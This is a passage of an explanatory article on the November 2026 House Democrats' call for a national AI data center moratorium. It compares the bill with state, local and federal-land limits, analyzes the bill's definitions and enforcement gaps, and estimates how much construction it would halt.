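# The House Democrats' call of November 2026 for a national moratorium on new AI data centers

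## The call of November 17, 2026 and its background

On November 17, 2026, a group of sitting and newly elected Democrats in the US House of Representatives called for a national moratorium, or temporary legal halt, on new AI data centers. These centers house the computers that train or run artificial intelligence systems. The group asked Congress to pass the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (the Moratorium Act), which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York had introduced in their respective chambers earlier that year. The bill would stop construction until Congress passes laws to regulate AI.

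The call came two weeks after midterm elections in which Democrats won both the House and the Senate. Edwards (2026) reported in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* that data centers were a significant issue in races across the country. The new majorities take their seats on January 3, 2027.

### The press conference

Food & Water Watch, a group that campaigns on food, water and climate, hosted the event outside the Capitol. The fullest account is *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026), by Shauneen Miranda of the news service States Newsroom, published in the Times Republican, an Iowa newspaper. It features two sitting lawmakers, two about to take office, and advocates for the bill.

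Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, one of the first cosponsors of the House bill, is the senior Democrat on the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which most major bills reach the House floor. McGovern said it was time for Americans "from across the political spectrum" to demand a nationwide moratorium, and asked for "an immediate change to the status quo." He directed much of his criticism at President Donald Trump's administration, which has pushed for more data centers. "The alarm bells are flashing," he said, and the White House was "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI." *Congressmen Call For Moratorium On Data Centers* (2026), from the Massachusetts radio station NewsRadio 560 WHYN, reported that McGovern also accused "big tech oligarchs" of poisoning the water, driving up energy costs and displacing jobs.

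Chellie Pingree of Maine is the top Democrat on the House Appropriations subcommittee that oversees the Interior Department's funding, and is in line to chair it in the next Congress. Speaking about the cost of living, she said data centers were "driving up the costs even further" at a time when energy prices were "already sky high in places like Maine." She added that they strain the grid, pollute air and water, and worsen people's health and daily lives.

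The two members-elect, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan, also called for a halt to new AI data centers. Lawrence had the most direct electoral stake in the issue. He co-founded the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate organization, and had just beaten the Republican incumbent Tom Barrett in Michigan's 7th District, which covers Lansing and the surrounding countryside. Sledge (2026), in *Lesson From Lansing*, calls the district purple, meaning either party can win it, and describes a candidate who had fought new AI infrastructure there. According to Johnson (2026), in *Incoming Congressman*, opposition to data center projects became Lawrence's top issue.

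Lawrence had set out his reasons a week before the press conference. In Democracy Now!'s *Will Lawrence, Sunrise Movement Co-Founder, Elected to Congress on Anti-Data Center Platform* (2026), he said he was fighting for a federal moratorium "along with a pause on advanced AI development," which goes further than the bill. He then gave his own version of a developer's pitch to a small town. In it, the developer says the project will take a lot of water and more power than the grid can supply, and promises nothing about property values. If all goes well, the product will "put 10 or 20 million people out of work," and if it goes badly, "we may kill everybody by accident." The caricature is useful because it combines the local complaint about the building with the national complaint about the technology.

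Lawrence also had a reason related more to climate policy than to AI. Johnson recounts that Lawrence told the *New York Times* that data centers were "poisoning the entire conversation around the energy transition" in his district. People there see new transmission lines supplying data centers, and their hostility to data centers spreads to transmission and clean energy in general. At the time, Lawrence was arguing against a separate bipartisan bill to speed up permits for energy projects, which he hoped Congress would not pass before the new members arrived.

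On November 5, twelve days before the call, NJTODAY.NEWS's *Food & Water Watch says midterm results rebuke rapid AI data center buildout* (2026) reported that the advocacy group saw the elections as a win for candidates who opposed AI data centers and urged Congress to pass a national construction moratorium. In its form letter for supporters, *Congress*, the group cites the Moratorium Act by its bill numbers and asks for an "immediate halt" to all new data centers until comprehensive regulations are in place.

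The request on November 17 was therefore narrow, although the speeches were broad. The speakers asked Congress to pass a bill that had been in the Senate since March and in the House since June, and they announced no new bill or rules for data centers. Under the existing bill, the halt lasts until "legislation is enacted that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence." This condition does not quite fit some of what the speakers said. Everything on Pingree's list concerns the buildings: power bills, the grid, air and water. A law that only held down power bills would answer her first complaint but leave the moratorium in force, because the bill ties the halt to the regulation of AI.

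The call also came from a group within the party, not from its leadership. The Times Republican described the group as "leading and incoming" House Democrats, but "leading" can only refer to committee rank here. Hakeem Jeffries of New York leads the party in the House, and none of the four lawmakers spoke for him. Lawrence had told Democracy Now! that he would back Jeffries for speaker and demand that the leadership listen to progressive concerns, which suggests that the leaders had yet to be persuaded.

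### What an AI data center is, and how big

An ordinary data center stores files and runs websites, email and company records. An AI data center holds thousands of specialized chips, or hundreds of thousands in the largest cases, which are used to train and run AI models. During training, the chips process very large amounts of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjust the numbers inside a model to improve its predictions. A big training run can take months. Running the finished model requires new calculations for every question a user asks and every task a software agent carries out. People in the field call the computing capacity for both training and running models "compute."

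Training is a major reason the sites are so large. The chips working on one model have to exchange results constantly, so they work best packed close together and joined by very fast links. Almost all the electricity a site uses becomes heat, which the operator has to remove. Some cooling systems do this by evaporating water, which leads to complaints about water use. The fans and chillers make noise, and so do the backup generators when they run.

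Engineers measure a data center's size by the electric power it can draw, in megawatts (MW). One megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts. Daly (2026) reports in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, written for the Associated Press, that a typical AI data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households. That many households hold about a quarter of a million people, more than twice the population of Lansing. An American household draws about 1.2 kilowatts on average over the year, so 100,000 draw roughly 120 MW. One threshold in the Moratorium Act is 20 MW, the demand of some 16,000 or 17,000 households. Companies have announced single sites of 1,000 MW (a gigawatt) or more.

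### Why companies are building so many

Developers of AI models have found, fairly reliably, that more compute yields more capable models. They are also competing with one another, and none wants to run short of chips or the power to run them while a rival has both. Demand for computing grows with the number of users, because serving each one takes computing time after training is over. The federal government has mostly supported the expansion of computing capacity. Daly reports that Trump and other leaders regard AI as critical to the country's economic and national security. Some local officials have their own reasons to approve data centers, which can bring jobs, investment in infrastructure and tax revenue.

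Estimates of the data center boom's size vary considerably. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, who supports a moratorium, says in a statement from his office that data centers' electricity use doubled between 2017 and 2023 and could pass 15 percent of all US demand by 2030. A form letter from the climate group 350.org, *Tell Congress* (2026), cites *Consumer Reports* for a count of 1,489 data centers planned or under construction. If companies finish them all, according to the letter, data centers' combined demand will nearly double by 2028, from 80 to 150 gigawatts. Food & Water Watch's letter projects that demand will triple by the same year.

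These numbers do not fit together well. Eighty gigawatts running day and night would be about a sixth of all the electricity the United States uses, which is more than the share Pallone expects for 2030. The gigawatt figures probably measure what the sites could draw at full capacity, while Pallone's percentages measure what they consume. Seventy extra gigawatts across 1,489 sites is about 47 MW each, well under half of the Associated Press's typical AI site, so either many of the planned sites are small or not meant for AI, or the two numbers come from different lists. Developers also often apply to several utilities for one project before they choose a location, so any tally of plans will exceed what they build.

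National electricity consumption reached a record in 2024, and Daly reports that it should keep rising as data centers spread, so the boom is not in doubt. But the figures cited in the debate, "double," "triple" and "15 percent," don't all measure the same thing.

### How the bill came about

The idea of a national halt began outside Congress, with the organization that hosted the November press conference. In December 2025 more than 200 groups asked Congress for a moratorium on the approval and construction of new data centers. Davidson (2025), in *Lawmakers oppose greens' call for data center moratorium*, found that even the most progressive members might not support the request. Some Democrats wanted to regulate the growth of data centers but would not endorse a freeze. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, dismissed the idea and said the groups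 should work to expand renewable energy instead.

According to *Data center moratorium gains traction among Hill progressives* (Portuondo, 2026), only Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, appeared at first to take up the groups' letter, which Food & Water Watch had led. By March 10, 2026, when Portuondo was writing, a handful of other lawmakers had begun to join him. Representative Maxwell Frost of Florida was already responding to objections, saying, "This doesn't mean we're anti-innovation."

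Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez presented the legislation on March 25, 2026, and Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 4214, the same day. He emphasized democratic control more than electricity. He said Congress was "way behind where it should be" in understanding AI, and that a "handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" should not be left to decide the future of the economy. Earlier that month, Trump had brought large technology companies to the White House, where they pledged to build or buy new power generation for their data centers and to pay for infrastructure upgrades. Sanders responded that voters needed more than voluntary assurances. Daly judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber because most lawmakers in both parties had rejected a moratorium.

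Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, three months later, on June 24, with nine initial cosponsors, including McGovern but not Pingree. In a release from her office, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), she gave three examples of harm: the immigration agency ICE working with AI companies to surveil Americans, sexually explicit deepfakes of women and children, and construction that inflates electric bills. Only the last concerns the data centers themselves. She attributed all three to "the absence of federal legislation to regulate AI," and the bill would accordingly hold back the industry's physical expansion until Congress has written rules for its products.

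The House bill did not quickly gain much support. A week after its introduction, Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* that the Energy and Commerce Committee would soon vote on legislation about data centers and energy, but that a moratorium was not under consideration.

Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reported that Senator Hawley, a Missouri Republican, urged his colleagues in the week before the press conference to act on AI before they lost their majority, and that his plans included a moratorium on data centers. In February he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill to make data centers supply their own power so that other customers would not pay for it. That bill would let construction continue under conditions, while the Moratorium Act would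 stop it. If Congress does not pass the act by January 3, 2027, both versions will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

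## What a moratorium is and how it differs from other limits on data centers

A moratorium is defined by what it halts, where it applies, who authorizes it, and what ends it. Under the Moratorium Act, Congress would halt the construction of new AI data centers nationwide until laws that regulate AI are passed. Newspapers will often use the word "moratorium" for different policies that don't match the Act on all of these points.

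The law firm Perkins Coie, in *The Rack Report* (2026), describes local data center moratoriums as regulatory "time-outs" and distinguishes them from outright bans. A town stops approving projects while it revises land-use rules that were not written for buildings of this size. A moratorium with an end date expires even if the government does nothing, but one that ends only when somebody meets a condition could last indefinitely. Some in the industry see little difference between a moratorium and a ban. An article on the property site CommercialSearch, *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*, includes the view that "in the context of speed to market, it might as well be a ban."

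### New York's pause on state permits

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which made New York the first state to pause permits for large data centers. As the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026), the order directs the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to stop processing discretionary approvals, which officials have some freedom to refuse. These include certain permits for air pollution, wetlands and stormwater. The order covers building or expanding any data center that uses or can use 50 MW or more, except facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

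New York's order falls well short of a ban on construction. Developers can probably go ahead if their state permits were complete by July 14 or if their projects need only local zoning and building permits, because the order does not affect local approvals. Even so, it could affect a lot of planned construction. Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* reports that data center requests waiting for a grid connection in New York totaled nearly 12 gigawatts in May 2026. That is the demand of about 100 typical AI data centers, and more than two-thirds of it joined the queue in 2025.

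Lawyers give different accounts of when New York's pause will end. In *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, Kosek and Lee (2026) told clients of the firm Anderson Kill that it lasts "up to one year." Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, says it lasts until the state's Department of Public Service completes a study of data centers' environmental effects, for which the order sets no deadline. According to Tom's Hardware's *New York enacts one-year data center ban*, the governor's office said it would lift the pause once the study was final. Under all three accounts, the pause ends early if the study takes less than a year. They conflict on whether the pause would continue past a year if the study takes longer, which matters to developers with frozen applications.

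New York may soon have a second, stricter pause. The legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, before Hochul acted, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill would also pause state permits for a year, but starting at 20 MW, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). It would also place new obligations on developers. A statute would have firmer legal footing than the order, since Davis Wright Tremaine considers it unsettled whether the governor can suspend permits by executive action. The bill had not yet reached Hochul's desk on December 2, when Dalban (2026) reported on a rally for it in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*.

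Other states have considered moratoriums without enacting them. Maine's legislature passed one on data centers of 20 MW or more, to run until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it. The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) lists that veto and a Georgia bill that would stop local governments from permitting data centers until December 2028.

### Town and county moratoriums

Most of the moratoriums now in force are local. On May 18, 2026, for example, the Denver City Council halted data center construction for a year. The halt does not apply in the suburbs. Many local pauses are shorter. Coweta County, Georgia, chose 180 days, and Prince George's County, Maryland, chose six months.

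Nobody has a reliable national count. Deseret News (2026) cited a tracker that listed 69 jurisdictions with active moratoriums in April, most lasting six to twelve months. A June headline in The Information put bans and moratoriums at more than 300. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, counted 54 local moratoriums at the end of July, according to S&P Global. In August the National League of Cities counted 76 local governments that had attempted a moratorium or a permanent ban, most of them successfully, though the true number was probably higher, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). The highest and most recent figure, 632 jurisdictions, comes from *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026), published on September 10 by GatherGov, a company that extracts data from local government meeting records.

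The totals do not rise steadily over time, so growth alone can't explain why they differ. Differences in counting method probably explain more. A researcher who relies on news coverage will miss small townships, while software that scans thousands of agendas may count pauses that never took effect or have since expired.

State figures suggest that the lower national totals are undercounts. The construction-trades blog TradesmenUp cites a newspaper's count of 14 counties and 20 municipalities with moratoriums in North Carolina in early September, up from 11 and 17 a month before. CommercialSearch reports at least 20 municipalities with moratoriums in Ohio. Together, the two states have at least 54, which was the Bipartisan Policy Center's total for the whole country some weeks earlier. The national total looks more likely to be in the hundreds than in the dozens, but the figure of 632 comes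 from one vendor and is nearly three months old.

### A ban limited to federal land

On the morning of the House Democrats' press conference, the news organization ProPublica reported on a different effort in Congress. *Democrats in Washington Move to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands* (Olalde, 2026) reported that a dozen Democrats wanted to ban or limit data centers on public land, or to investigate whether members of the Trump administration stood to profit from them. One of these Democrats, Senator Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada, was working on a bill to regulate such projects rather than ban them. ProPublica had earlier revealed that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who leads the White House's AI push, had tens of millions of dollars invested in AI companies. Burgum replied that his ethics and financial reporting were "clean as a whistle."

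The Bureau of Land Management, part of the Interior Department, approved the first AI data center on public land in June 2026, so the issue is new. *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?* (Groetzinger, 2026), written for the advocacy group Center for Western Priorities, says that the bureau held no public comment period and prepared no new environmental review. The bureau amended an existing permit to use the land. *Ban AI Data Centers on Public Lands*, from the campaign site 5 Calls, adds that the bureau had originally approved the 76-acre site for a solar project.

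The most specific proposal from November is H.R. 11002, which Representative Maxine Dexter of Oregon introduced on November 11 with 13 cosponsors. According to *Dexter Bill Would Ban Data Center Construction on National Forest and Interior* (2026), from DataCenterFeed, a trade site that drafts its articles with AI, the bill would prohibit data centers in the national forests and on land that the Interior Department manages. It would also return land to federal ownership if the government transferred it to someone who then used it for a data center without approval from Congress.

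Representative Rashida Tlaib of Michigan has gone further with H.R. 9939, which, according to 5 Calls, would permanently ban large AI data centers on all federal land and require the removal of existing ones. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Tlaib drafted in June, counts military land as federal land but excludes land held in trust for Indian tribes.

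Either bill would have blocked the Nevada project, but neither would affect data centers on private land, the kind Lawrence's future constituents in Michigan were fighting.

### Rules on who pays

The Ratepayer Protection Act, H.R. 9340, has by far the most support of any data center measure in Congress, but it would not halt data center construction. The House passed it 417 to 3 on September 16, 2026, after the Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 52 to 0 in July. Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) lists the three who voted no as Tlaib, Summer Lee of Pennsylvania and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, all Democrats. Ocasio-Cortez, McGovern and Pingree were not among them. Tom Barrett, the Republican whom Lawrence unseated in November, cosponsored the bill.

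The bill addresses one way a data center can raise its neighbors' electricity bills. Suppose a utility spends $200 million on a substation and power lines for one new campus. If the utility spreads that cost over all its customers, ratepayers who will never use the campus help pay for the upgrade, and if the developer pulls out, they may have to pay for all of it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), the committee's text, sets a federal standard requiring the data center to pay the "full, incremental cost" of any upgrade it makes necessary, even if it later cancels its contract. The utility would have to obtain financial assurances or contributions before starting work. The standard applies to new contracts with data centers that have a peak demand of 100 MW or more at a single site.

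But states would only have to consider the standard. Each state's regulators would have one year to begin and two years to decide, and they could reject it. States that have already considered a comparable standard would not have to do so again. Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the ranking member of the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, said that the bill "does nothing to meaningfully address the rising costs" of building AI data centers. *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) reports that analysts at ClearView Energy Partners expected the bill to "largely reinforce" changes that states were already making. The bill's weakness may help explain the margin, since a member could vote for it without imposing anything on a state or a company.

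Hawley and Blumenthal's *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), the GRID Act or S. 3852, is much stricter. It would require private data centers of 20 MW or more to get all their electricity, including backup power, from sources separate from the grid. The rule would take effect 180 days after enactment and apply to every center not yet operating, including half-built sites designed to connect to the grid. Existing centers could stay on the grid for up to ten years if the Energy Department certified each year that they were not raising other customers' rates, or if they paid to offset the effect. The penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day. The Senate referred the bill to Heinrich's committee in February.

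People usually class the GRID Act as a guardrail, a standing rule that lets construction continue. In its first years, though, it might stop more projects than New York's pause does, because developers who can't get generating equipment can't open their data centers. It would do little about some of the other complaints Pingree and McGovern raised. For example, a site that burns gas in its own turbines avoids raising its neighbors' electricity bills but adds to their air pollution, within existing legal limits.

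### Permanent bans and slowdowns in AI development

A permanent ban lasts until a government repeals it. Groton, Connecticut, first passed a one-year moratorium on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned those larger than 12,500, according to *Bans and Moratoriums* by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. The ban excludes anything on the scale of the AI industry's current projects, which are far larger than 12,500 square feet, but a company can again put a small server facility in Groton. The town used its moratorium as the kind of "time-out" Perkins Coie describes, pausing development and then writing a lasting, narrower rule. Permanent bans are still rare. Deseret News reported four as of April, and voters in Monterey Park, California, have since approved another, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

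A slowdown in AI development would limit what companies do with their computers. Lawrence's "pause on advanced AI development" is one such proposal, and the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* also concerns the development of AI models rather than buildings. A company under a training limit could still build a data center outside Lansing and run its existing models there. The Moratorium Act would stop it from starting construction but let it keep training new models on chips it had already installed. The construction halt would therefore slow AI development only to the extent that it left developers short of compute, while a training limit would not directly help a family living next to a data center's generators.

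| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves alone | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium Act (proposed) | New AI data centers nationwide | Training at existing sites | Federal laws regulating AI |
| New York's pause | Discretionary state environmental permits, 50 MW and up | Local permits, smaller sites | An impact study, or one year |
| Denver's moratorium | Construction in the city | Sites outside the city | One year |
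| H.R. 11002 (proposed) | Data centers on National Forest and Interior land | Private land | Repeal |
| Ratepayer Protection Act (passed the House) | Nothing directly | Construction | Repeal |
| GRID Act (proposed) | Grid power for new private sites, 20 MW and up | Sites with their own power | Repeal |
| Groton's ban | Data centers over 12,500 square feet in the town | Smaller ones | Repeal |
| Pause on advanced AI development (proposed) | Work on the most advanced models | Construction | Depends on the terms |

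The size thresholds affect which data centers are covered. A typical AI site, at about 120 MW, is above every threshold given in megawatts. Figures from 350.org imply an average of 47 MW for planned data centers, and a site of that size is below New York's threshold and the House bill's but above the GRID Act's.

### The argument that only a national halt works

Hundreds of towns and one large state are already pausing data centers. In *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, the AI Now Institute argues that a federal moratorium would address a collective action problem that local refusals create. A town that rejects a project protects itself only if the project isn't built next door, and developers sometimes respond to opposition by choosing a nearby district with weaker rules. The institute gives the example of a project that a developer moved across the state line after it met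 resistance in Memphis, Tennessee. The institute says the same people still breathe the air and drink the water the project affects. For this example, it cites a news report on a $20 billion data center that Elon Musk's company xAI planned to build in Mississippi.

Memphis is a good example, because even a statewide moratorium in Tennessee would not have prevented the move. But it is only one case, and the institute gives no figure for how many rejected projects reappear nearby. TradesmenUp cites midyear data from the real estate firm CBRE that show record national construction despite many local pauses. Developers moving their projects could explain this, as the institute's argument suggests, but so could pauses that covered only a small share of the places where developers wanted to build.

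The usual reply is that local consent already takes care of local harm. Hochul leaned this way before signing the pause. In June, the Washington Examiner's *New York on track to pass yearlong data center ban* reported that she had suggested leaving such decisions to local governments. On this view, a project's move from an unwilling town to a willing one is not a failure, because the second town has weighed the noise, traffic and water use against the jobs and tax revenue and accepted the trade. A national halt would prevent the second town from making that choice.

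This is persuasive for harms that stay mostly within the place that consents, such as noise. But the AI Now Institute points out that when a data center connects to the grid in one town, electricity bills can rise throughout the utility's service region, including in towns that refused the data center. Air pollution also crosses boundaries, and so can the effects of drawing on a shared water supply. The host town's consent doesn't cover everyone affected by these harms.

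The reply also assumes that towns are free to refuse data centers, but some are not. Residents of Boulder City, Nevada, had no say when the federal government approved a data center on public land within the city's jurisdiction (Hoplamazian, 2026, *Trump is losing the battle with public opinion on data centers*). Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a pause after a state senator threatened legal action and told them that the county had no authority to impose one (Kiowa County Press, *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials*). In Lordstown, Ohio, the developer of a proposed $3.6 billion data center is suing the village over its ban and moratorium.

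So local consent is not enough, but that does not show that a national halt is needed, because each gap has a narrower remedy. A binding cost rule would deal with bills that spread across a service region, Dexter's bill would deal with Boulder City, and a state law could give Texas counties the power they lack. Any of these, applied everywhere, would also give developers less reason to move. The movement of projects supports a uniform national rule, but that rule could be a guardrail rather than a halt. Companies could also avoid a national halt by building abroad.

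The AI Now Institute argues for a halt in particular because it would give towns, states and utility commissions time to write their rules before more projects arrive. It wants the moratorium to be "time-bound" and any federal law to leave those bodies free to be stricter. It cites the bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez as a strong example, but that bill's halt would continue even if every state and town had finished writing its rules.

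## Which facilities and what work the moratorium bill would stop

The Moratorium Act would halt work on some computing sites that run no AI, and it would leave alone some data centers larger than many AI sites. Both results follow from section 3(a) of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which defines an "artificial intelligence data center." As a logical formula, the definition is:

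AI data center = connected site AND common ownership or control AND [AI models at scale OR (more than 20 MW AND (racks supplied with 20 kW or more OR liquid cooling))]

The bill treats buildings and equipment on a single site, or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites," as one facility if the same entity, or entities under common control, own or operate them. A developer therefore can't avoid the bill by dividing a campus among subsidiaries. The rule also applies to multi-occupant buildings, so a landlord can't avoid it by renting space to many tenants.

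A facility then has to meet either a use test or a power test. A site of any size meets the use test if it develops or operates AI models "at scale." A site meets the power test, whatever its computers are used for, if its rated capacity or peak load is above 20 megawatts and it either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack (the metal cabinet that holds the computers) or uses liquid cooling. The liquid has to reach individual components or surround the hardware, so ordinary air conditioning that runs on chilled water doesn't count.

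A thousand racks at 20 kilowatts each draw 20 MW, and the cooling system takes the site over the threshold. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing*, updated the day before the press conference, an advanced graphics processing unit (GPU), the main type of AI chip, can draw up to 1,000 watts, about four times as much as a typical general-purpose processor. A 20-kilowatt rack can therefore power at most 20 such GPUs, and fewer in practice because memory and networking also use power. A denser rack with 72 of them would need at least 72 kilowatts, and about 280 of those racks would reach 20 MW.

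Dense racks and liquid cooling are thus imperfect proxies for AI hardware, which runs hot. Other bills use different criteria. The Congressional Research Service lists a threshold of 50 MW in the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act and 100 MW in the RECLAIM Act, and suggests that the thresholds may vary because it is hard to distinguish AI data centers from traditional ones in law.

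### Hard cases

| Facility or work | Would the bill stop it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| New 12 MW site answering chatbot queries | Probably | Too small for the power test, but it operates AI models, arguably "at scale" |
| New 30 MW air-cooled center with 10 kW racks, holding bank records | No | Large, but without dense racks, liquid cooling or AI at scale |
| New 25 MW liquid-cooled weather supercomputer | Yes | Meets the power test, so its purpose is irrelevant |
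| Three new adjacent 8 MW buildings with one owner | Depends on the equipment | They count as one 24 MW site, which still needs dense racks, liquid cooling or AI at scale |
| Rest of a half-built AI campus | Yes | Construction may not "proceed" |
| New servers in an existing AI data center | Unclear | The bill does not define "upgrading" |

Whether the bill covers the chatbot site depends on the words "at scale," which it doesn't define. The use test and the power test are alternatives, so the bill could cover a 12 MW site even though the power threshold is 20 MW. The site's owner could argue that Congress would not have set that threshold if it had meant to cover a smaller site, but applying the threshold to both tests would make the use test nearly redundant. Twelve megawatts could power somewhat fewer than 12,000 advanced GPUs, enough to serve many chatbot users. The definition doesn't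 settle the harder case of a hospital that runs an image-reading model on a few racks.

The bank's center falls narrowly outside the definition. The bill refers to delivering 20 kilowatts to "a single server rack," so on a literal reading one such rack among 3,000 would bring in the whole site, though a court might reject that reading. The center must also fall outside the use test. If the bank screens every card payment with a fraud-detection model, it may be operating AI at scale.

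The weather supercomputer shows that the bill can also reach too far. Unlike New York's order, the Moratorium Act has no exemption for research or education, and it has none for public agencies or the military. This breadth looks deliberate, because *Section by Section*, the sponsors' own summary, also presents high power combined with dense racks or liquid cooling as an alternative criterion to AI use. The sponsors apparently accepted some overreach to get a test that an inspector can apply without finding out what software a company runs.

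The owner of the three 8 MW buildings might try to get below the threshold by selling one. That works only if the buyer is unrelated and also runs the building, because a building the seller still operates stays in the total. On a very broad reading, the phrase "otherwise connected sites" would cover distant data centers linked by optical fiber, making a company's whole network one facility. That reading would probably fail, since courts usually interpret a catch-all phrase in light of the words before it, which here describe physical closeness.

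Construction on a half-built campus would have to stop the day the bill becomes law, because from then on it "may not commence or proceed." The bill has no grace period and no exception for projects that already have permits and financing, or even for putting a roof on an unfinished hall before winter. *Section by Section* describes a halt to "all new AI data center projects," which sounds narrower than the bill's "new or existing," but the bill's wording would control. A developer might argue that an empty shell isn't yet "used" for AI, but this wouldn't help a large campus, because the power test covers sites "designed" for dense racks or liquid cooling. Finished halls could keep running, because the bill does not restrict operation.

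Replacing servers is the most important of the unclear cases. The definition counts equipment and server racks as part of the data center, so installing new racks changes the regulated facility even if the building stays the same. Swapping a failed server for an identical one looks like repair, while filling a hall with the latest GPUs looks like an upgrade. Most replacements fall between these, because manufacturers stop selling old models and the new ones are faster. If "upgrading" includes such replacements, computing capacity at existing sites would stop growing and then shrink as machines failed. If it excludes them, companies could keep adding capacity in their present buildings by installing more efficient chips, and the moratorium would slow AI development much less.

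It is also unclear whether the bill covers conversions. Suppose the bank leases its 30 MW center to an AI company, which installs liquid cooling. The site was not an AI data center before the work, so the company wasn't "upgrading" an existing one. It may not be "constructing" a new one either, because the building is already there. A judge who looked to the bill's purpose would probably stop the conversion, but developers would have good reason to test the question in court. The Congressional Research Service reports more than 5,000 operating data centers in the United States, many of them general-purpose.

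The House version doesn't clarify any of this, because the draft that Ocasio-Cortez's office published, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), has the same definition and the same halt, word for word. The law firm WilmerHale calls the two bills identical in *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. The House draft repeats the Senate's figure for Elon Musk's wealth, $826.6 billion "as of the date of introduction," although the bills were introduced three months apart. The practical difference is that the Senate sent its version to the Commerce Committee, while the House sent its version to Energy and Commerce, and also to Foreign Affairs because the bill would restrict exports of computing hardware.

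### Reports, inspections and the missing penalty

The bill would also require the Secretary of Energy to publish a quarterly report with information on each AI data center, including those already operating. The reports would cover water and energy use, greenhouse gas emissions, air quality at the site's edge, wastewater, cooling chemicals, noise, wages, jobs, financing, and agreements with utilities and governments. Some other proposals would require far less. According to *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (Offutt, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the Clean Cloud Act of 2025 would give two federal agencies authority to collect data on annual electricity consumption.

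Each report must include a certification that the data center "has not utilized any Federal, State, or local subsidies." Many states give data centers tax breaks, so many operators could not truthfully certify this, and the bill has no provision for such cases.

To gather and check the information, the Secretary could issue subpoenas (legal orders to produce documents or testimony), send written questions, inspect sites, and make future permits conditional on compliance. The power over permits may have limited effect, because state and local governments control most of the land use and construction approvals that a data center needs, and the Energy Department controls few of them.

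A company that kept building despite the moratorium would be breaking federal law, but the Moratorium Act sets no fine or prison term and assigns no agency to order the work to stop. The GRID Act, by contrast, sets a daily fine. The Moratorium Act also does not give neighbors a right to sue, and federal courts rarely infer such a right when Congress has not written one.

Even without a penalty in the bill, the Justice Department could probably ask a federal judge for an injunction, an order to stop building, and the judge could punish anyone who defied it. Large projects also depend on lenders, insurers and utilities, few of which would want to support construction that federal law forbids. The lack of a penalty would matter more where it is unclear whether the bill applies. A company replacing servers, for example, could adopt the reading that suits it and wait for the government to sue,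 without running up fines in the meantime.

### How much planned construction the bill would catch

No public list sorts planned data centers by rack power and cooling method, so an estimate has to start from their total power. Wiseman (2026), writing at Penn State, cites a count of more than 1,500 new data centers in development as of April 2026. She warns that such counts vary substantially because some definitions of "data center" include a few servers in a closet. 350.org's letter to Congress gives a similar figure of 1,489 planned or unfinished centers and implies that they would add about 70 gigawatts of demand.

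Those two numbers give a lower bound on how much capacity is at sites above the bill's 20 MW threshold. Even if all 1,489 sites drew exactly 20 MW, they would account for only about 30 gigawatts. At least 40 gigawatts, or 57 percent of the total, must therefore belong to sites above the threshold.

The true share is probably higher. If half the sites are below the threshold and average 10 MW, they account for about 7 gigawatts and the larger sites for 63. Some of the larger sites will be ordinary air-cooled centers that the bill doesn't cover. If these make up a fifth of that capacity, the bill would stop about 50 gigawatts of planned construction, compared with the letter's figure of 80 gigawatts for data centers already operating. Small AI sites that meet the use test would add a little to that total.

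The 50-gigawatt figure depends on guesses about the mix of project sizes and the conventional share. The doubts about the letter's figures apply even to the lower bound. A 20 MW threshold fairly clearly exempts a much larger share of projects than of megawatts, because a few very large campuses account for so much of the power. The estimate leaves out upgrades at existing sites, which the bill would also stop.

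### Whether Congress has the power to halt construction

States and towns have traditionally handled zoning and building permits, and the Constitution gives Congress only certain listed powers. Opponents could argue that none of those powers lets Congress decide what a company builds on its own land within a state.

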